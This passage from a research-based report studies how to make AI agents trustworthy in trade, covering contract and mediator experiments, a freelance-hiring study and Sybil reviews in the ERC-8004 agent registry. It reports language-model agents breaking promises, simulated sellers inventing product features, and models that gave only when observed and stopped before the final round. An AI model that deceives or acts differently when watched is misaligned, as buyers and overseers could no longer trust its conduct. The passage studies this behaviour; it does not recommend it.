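| Reputation, longer record | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

In theory, the mechanisms should have done equally well, because Tewolde and colleagues proved that each can support full cooperation among rational players, given suitable information and enough future rounds. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of them, so the agents still had to find the better, cooperative equilibrium.

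### Why contracts and mediators did best

With a good contract or mediator, cooperating is an agent's best choice even if its partner is selfish, so the agent doesn't have to predict what its partner will do or decide whether to trust it. The group also needed only one agent to make a good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the other players did.

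Contracts outperformed mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator, even when doing so would have benefited them. With contracts, nearly all agents signed the winning proposal and then faced a simple choice.

Repetition and reputation require more of the agents, which have to start by cooperating, notice defections, punish them and know when to stop punishing. With reputation, all the models except the two versions of Gemini often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had a record. Agents also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history, so a good record was not rewarded. Giving the agents more information made the results worse.

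These results look much less favourable to reputation than those of the gossip experiments, and differences in design may explain part of the gap. The gossip experiments ran each population on a single model, whereas CoopEval mixed stronger and weaker models. Zhu and colleagues also reminded agents in their prompts that messages about them were permanent and could affect how others treated them. CoopEval gave agents past results and let them work out how to use that information.

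Tewolde and colleagues also modelled what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Scores rose to 99% under repetition and to about 100% with mediators and contracts, because models that cooperated badly lost their users. Without a mechanism, the score fell from 7% to 2%, because users left the more cooperative models instead. The researchers could not do this calculation for reputation.

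The comparison favours contracts and mediators in one respect, because the experiment's software enforced them perfectly, at no cost, and had complete information about what each player had done. A contract in the $100 market would depend on an imperfect check of whether the seller had delivered. Repetition is less demanding because each agent only needs to remember how its partner treated it.

### Contracts the agents write for themselves

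Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied a richer game in which agents could break some promises while others were enforced. Two agents cross a small board of red and blue squares, and entering a square uses up a chip of its colour. One agent has only red chips and the other only blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each chip left over earns 5. An agent can promise to supply the chip for a square that its partner will need later, but the promise isn't binding.

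The researchers tested six models on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself. On average, agents broke 32% of their promises, and the rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 30B. The average overstates deliberate betrayal because it includes cases where agents had run out of chips and could not keep their promises.

The researchers then let agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a language model turned the agreement into structured data listing who would pay for which squares. Both agents had to approve it, and the game then made the payments automatically. An agent that couldn't make a payment it owed scored zero. These contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

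In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language. Before each move, a language model reread the negotiation and decided whether the contract covered that move. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players reached the goal 46% of the time with this kind of contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a coded contract.

The ordinary-language and coded contracts each covered about 2.6 squares per game, but finishing a game on these boards took four, so the players still had to trade for the rest. They agreed on only half as many further trades with an ordinary-language contract as with a coded one. When they turned down a trade, they cited the contract as their reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for coded contracts. The incomplete agreement seems to have made them think they had already solved the problem.

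On some boards, one player could reach the goal without help. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's score on these boards by 68%, but the stronger player did not gain significantly. A self-interested agent in the stronger position would therefore have had little reason to sign. The evidence is also limited because all but one of the models played each board only once per type of contract, and no model played against a different model.

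### Learning to commit

Language models are trained on text about contracts and promises, so their behaviour in these games may partly reflect human habits. The agents in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* were small neural networks without this training. They learned by trial and error to increase their own reward.

In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others propose, and then decides whether to commit. The environment carries out the proposals if all the agents commit; otherwise, everyone chooses freely. No agent has to reveal its code or strategy.

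In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. When no joint commitment was in force, their probability of cooperating fell to zero. They also learned to refuse to commit when the partner proposed to defect, so a partner that always proposed defection could not exploit them. Agents that learned without a commitment stage ended up defecting.

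The researchers also tried a game in which, each round, either one player gains 2 points and the other loses 1, or both get nothing, so no agreement about a single round can benefit both. But agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, which earns each of them 1 point every two rounds. In a public goods game, a version of the method that rewards agents for proposing deals that benefit everyone also worked with up to ten players, who agreed more than 99% of the time.

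### Honest behaviour and honest disposition

The agents that learned to commit kept every joint commitment because the environment gave them no way to break one, and they defected whenever they were free to. An observer who saw only the rounds with commitments would see perfect cooperation and learn nothing about how the agents behave without commitments.

The language models followed a similar pattern. Most of the models in CoopEval defected without a mechanism and cooperated much more with one, and the reason they stated most often was their own payoff. Reasoning models gave when others would hear about it and mostly stopped when they knew the game would end. The simulated sellers invented features when lying carried no penalty. These results are evidence that suitable incentives can produce honest behaviour but, as with bonds, not that the agent has an honest disposition, because a deceiver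 would respond in the same way.

The experiments also don't show that the models are inherently dishonest. The models were usually instructed to maximise their own score, and defecting in a game where nobody has promised anything isn't lying. False product claims and deliberately broken promises are stronger evidence of dishonesty, but the agents responsible had also been instructed to compete or score points.

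The difference matters most when a seller meets one large temptation. If δ is 0.9, an honest seller's future business in the $100 market is worth $270. That is enough to deter it from stealing an extra $70, but not from stealing $5,000 on a contract that would earn it $500 honestly. To forgo the extra $4,500, the seller would have to value its future business at least as much as the earnings from 150 more sales, which requires a δ above 0.993. Other agents could not tell from a thousand honest $100 sales whether the seller would steal the $5,000, because cheating on any of those sales would have cost it more than it gained.

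A better test is to watch an agent when it knows it can no longer gain from being honest. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes close to this in the rounds that the models knew were the last, where some of the models without extended reasoning kept giving. They could have done so because they had an honest disposition or because they failed to work out that they had nothing left to gain.

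## Field data from a hiring platform and from public agent registries

Researchers designed the games and markets described so far. Two real markets, a freelance hiring website and a set of public registries for AI agents, offer evidence of what happens when people can easily imitate a signal or a good record.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used the platform's internal records to find out whether proposals still helped employers choose once language models could write them. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, 2.7 million applications and 212,000 workers between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added its own tool that drafts a proposal in one click. Employers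 cannot see who uses it.

The researchers first measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. They had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job details and understood the goal, and four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and the researchers scaled the total to run from 0 to 18. A proposal that was more than 96% identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

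The measure of effort was the time between a worker first opening the job post and submitting the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half.

In that period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a $25.67 price cut. Employers responded to tailoring, while general quality had no clear effect. Applications tended to score higher when the same worker spent longer on them. Workers who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Although most proposals took less than two minutes, they seem to have worked like education in Spence's model.

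After language models became common, most of these links weakened or disappeared. The later figures here come from jobs posted after March 26, 2024:

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a one-standard-deviation higher proposal score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a one-standard-deviation higher reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |
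| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point on the proposal | +1.7 percentage points | None |

Proposals written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that workers had spent more time on scored lower. Time spent still predicted a five-star job almost as well as before, but employers could no longer infer it from the proposal. Scores varied more than before, and employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer use the difference to predict who would do the job well.

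The timing suggests that language models were responsible. Before ChatGPT, three extra points on a proposal raised a worker's chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%. This effect began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its tool. But other things changed too, such as the average number of applications per job, which rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert also had ratings only for hired workers, who may differ from the rest.

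### Who gets hired when proposals say nothing

These observations do not show whether employers ended up with worse workers, because nobody recorded the workers' ability. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers choose their price and effort and how employers choose among workers. They fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without written proposals.

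In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers had lost their best way to recognise able workers. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, so they found it harder to compete on price alone. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower prices made up for the lower quality.

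The simulation describes a complete loss of the signal, but real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024. The simulation also holds everything else constant. In the real market, the share of jobs that workers completed fell by only about 1%. This doesn't refute the simulation, because language models may also have helped weaker programmers finish their work.

The study is about ability and effort rather than honesty, and a freelancer who uses a writing tool is not necessarily deceiving anyone. But an AI agent can tailor an offer to every buyer with almost no effort, so a buyer should not take a tailored offer as a sign that the seller is careful.

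As the table shows, employers gave more weight to workers' reputations once proposals became less informative. Yet in the fitted model, reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on reputation also puts newcomers at a disadvantage and makes a false reputation more valuable.

### ERC-8004, a public registry for agents

An AI agent that wants to build a reputation needs somewhere to keep it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for public registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Agents from different organisations could use them to find and assess each other without depending on one company's platform. The standard went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and has three parts:

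- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a digital token. The token points to a file with the agent's name, its description and the addresses of its services.
- The Reputation Registry collects reviews. A reviewer posts a number with labels that describe what it measures, and can link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment.
- The Validation Registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work. A checker could repeat the work with its own money at stake, verify a zero-knowledge proof, or rely on a trusted execution environment.

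The Validation Registry could hold the strongest evidence, because its checks need not depend on customers' opinions. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working version of it on the three blockchains it studied up to May 13, 2026, so buyers there had only the registrations and reviews.

A record in these registries belongs to the token, not to a particular piece of software, and the reviews stay attached to the agent's number when the owner sells the token. A deceiver could therefore buy a good record, or keep one and replace the service behind it. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that even the same agent will rarely produce the same result twice, so a high score is a poor guide to how it will do for the next buyer.

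### Many registrations, few services

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. These are the main results from the October 2026 version of their study:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
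| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents left with no valid review | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

For the second row, the researchers counted services that agents declared in their files, although the study's summary calls these services "live". The share that worked may be lower.

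Many registrations contain almost nothing. On Ethereum, 53% of agents never linked to a file, and owners registered almost half of the agents in batches of up to 182. On BNB Smart Chain, most files are valid but repetitive. One description of a trading agent appears in the files of 49,187 agents, nearly all on that chain.

An empty registration is not necessarily fraudulent. People may reserve an identity before building the agent, and some platforms register identities for their users. Nookplot, a platform on Base, registered 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to other accounts. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are offering services.

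### Reviews from coordinated accounts

The Reputation Registry's only rule against self-promotion bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from reviewing the agent. An owner can get around this by posting the review from a new account.

Xiong and colleagues looked for such accounts by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer, since a new blockchain account usually needs some currency to pay fees. They flagged groups of reviewers whose first funds came from the same source, removed their reviews, and recalculated each agent's score. Across the three chains, about 28,400 of the 34,461 reviewed agents had no reviews left.

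A shared source of money is weaker evidence than a shared owner. An exchange, or a service that pays its users' fees, could fund many unrelated people. The method can also miss coordinated accounts, because it does not count a smart contract as a shared source.

Some groups of accounts almost certainly posted automated reviews. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 reviewing accounts. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 then did nothing more. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts that shared a funder wrote about three quarters of all the reviews.

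Few reviews include evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of reviews had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, about 94% of reviewers had never made the kind of transfer used by x402, a standard that lets agents pay for online services. Some of them might have used a free service or paid in another way.

The few reviews that cited a payment were no more reliable than reviews without evidence. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of each group. The registry does not check whether the payments happened. Even a genuine payment would prove little, because an operator can pay its own agent and lose only the fees.

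### The price of a better score

The registry's standard summary is the average of the selected reviews, and reviewers can post almost any number. If an agent has *n* reviews that average *m*, a single new review of

(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

changes the average to any target τ. For example, the most reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9. One review of about −155,000 would have reduced that to zero.

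Capping review scores at 100 would help only a little. To raise the average of an agent's *n* reviews from *m* to τ, an attacker would then need *n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ) reviews of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten reviews that average 80 would need ten more to reach 90, but Xiong and colleagues found that the typical agent needed only one. Posting a review usually cost $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum.

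In the $100 market, by comparison, a new name had to cost at least $70 before honesty paid better than cheating. The sums at stake in the registries are still much smaller. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the typical agent had received about $0.70 in total, which is still about 259 times the cost of a review.

The numbers can also be impossible to compare. Some reviewers rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100 under the same label, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. On Base, most values above 100 are amounts of revenue rather than ratings.

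### What the reviewers may have wanted

Patterns of payment and timing can suggest that one party controls many accounts, but they do not show why. On Ethereum, the flagged reviews look like an attempt to mislead buyers. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the reviewed agents that had a valid file and a declared service, compared with 26% of all reviewed agents. When such an agent also had other reviews, the flagged reviews typically raised its score by about 16 points.

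On Base, flagged reviewers rated almost everything, including 98.5% of the reviewed agents that had no registration file. Praise could hardly win customers for an agent that lists no service. The operators may have been testing software or hoping for the rewards some blockchain projects give active accounts. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged reviews gave lower ratings on average than the others, which also does not fit simple self-promotion.

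A coordinated review may still be accurate, since someone using a false identity can give a good agent the score it deserves. The researchers did not know how well the agents had served their customers and did not investigate whether any buyer had lost money because of a misleading score. Their data support the conclusion that buyers can't rely on these scores, but do not show how many of the agents are dishonest.

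### Two other studies of the Ethereum registry

Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, examined the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. The pseudonymous researcher OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, covered a longer period on the same chain. Their results are close to those of Xiong and colleagues for Ethereum:

| | Data up to | Agents | With a declared service | With at least one review |
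|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafrur and Khusumanegara | April 9, 2026 | 10,000 | 0.7% | 6.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues | May 13, 2026 | 32,343 | 3% | 4.8% |
| OB-David | June 9, 2026 | About 34,000 | Not reported | 4.8% |

The difference in declared services may come from the choice of agents. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 13,000 registrations on the first day, so the first 10,000 agents probably all registered that day. People who rushed to register may have been less likely to have a service ready.

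Mafrur and Khusumanegara measured how concentrated the reviews were instead of tracing who funded the reviewers. One account had written 645 of the 980 reviews, and only 18 agents had reviews from more than one account. So even after removing every coordinated group, a buyer could be reading a single reviewer's opinion.

OB-David asked whether agents were reviewing each other, which would begin a network of trust among them. Such reviews were rare. Most reviews came from ordinary accounts, which OB-David took as a sign that people were still responsible for the activity. But an AI agent can also control an ordinary account, so we can't tell from the blockchain whether people or agents wrote those reviews.

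Readers of OB-David's analysis suggested that agents might be cooperating without recording it on the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation, especially on Ethereum, where fees are high, and noted that Base had many more reviews. However, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the Base reviews.

Agents may still be trading without leaving reviews. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, June 2026) analysed 11.64 million x402 payments. All these studies cover the first few months of a new technology, and later users may behave differently.

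### Leaving the filtering to others

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that Sybil attacks can use false reviews to inflate the reputation of fake agents. It describes its contribution as making reviews public in a common format, and expects others to build services that decide which reviewers to trust. A buyer that requests an average score from the registry must specify whose reviews to include.

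This division of labour lets a buyer of medical advice use a much stricter filter than a buyer of restaurant tips, and several competing filters would be harder to manipulate than one official score. But choosing honest reviewers is the same problem as choosing honest sellers, since a deceiver can imitate either. The designers expected a system for rating reviewers, but according to Xiong and colleagues it does not yet exist. Filtering also cannot help when an agent has no honest reviews, which is the case for most of the reviewed agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base.

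Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard. The registry could use the median instead of the average, so one extreme review would no longer matter. An attacker would then need to control about half of an agent's reviews, but flagged reviewers already wrote more than 90% of the reviews on two of the chains. Limiting the influence of each source of funds would be a stronger defence, although an operator could then fund its accounts from several sources.

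They also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their review. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8004* proposed that agents themselves put down deposits, which would grow with the value of the tasks they take on. After a complaint, independent judges would decide whether the agent should lose some of its deposit. Both proposals would make false identities more expensive, but they depend on how accurately disputes are settled.

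### Knowing who is behind an agent

Signed credentials could make false identities harder to create. For example, a trusted organisation could sign a statement that a certain key belongs to Company X's purchasing agent and that the agent may spend up to $200. Other agents could then check the signature and treat all of Company X's agents as one reviewer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity include its operator, software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour, not just a name or an account.

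In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Heather Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. She explains that if an agent overspends or reveals confidential information, someone has to work out who was involved, what authority they had given it and who should bear the loss. A credential can therefore deter cheating, because the operator can't just delete the account and return under another name. How well this works depends on whether anyone would enforce the rules. Few buyers would sue over $100, and an operator may be in another country or have no money.

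Identification also reduces privacy. Flanagan warns that services could link the activities of different agents to the person they work for. Somebody might learn that this person looked at flights, that the flight had to suit a medical condition, and that it was for a secret job interview. Agents' operators face a similar problem. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that a partner who only wants to know whether an agent complies with local rules also sees its capabilities, account and other identifiers.

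A credential, like any digital signature, proves only who sent a message. It makes an agent's statements more likely to be true only by making its operator easier to punish. Flanagan notes that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. Xiong and colleagues make the same point about website certificates, which confirm who owns a domain but not how the owner behaves.
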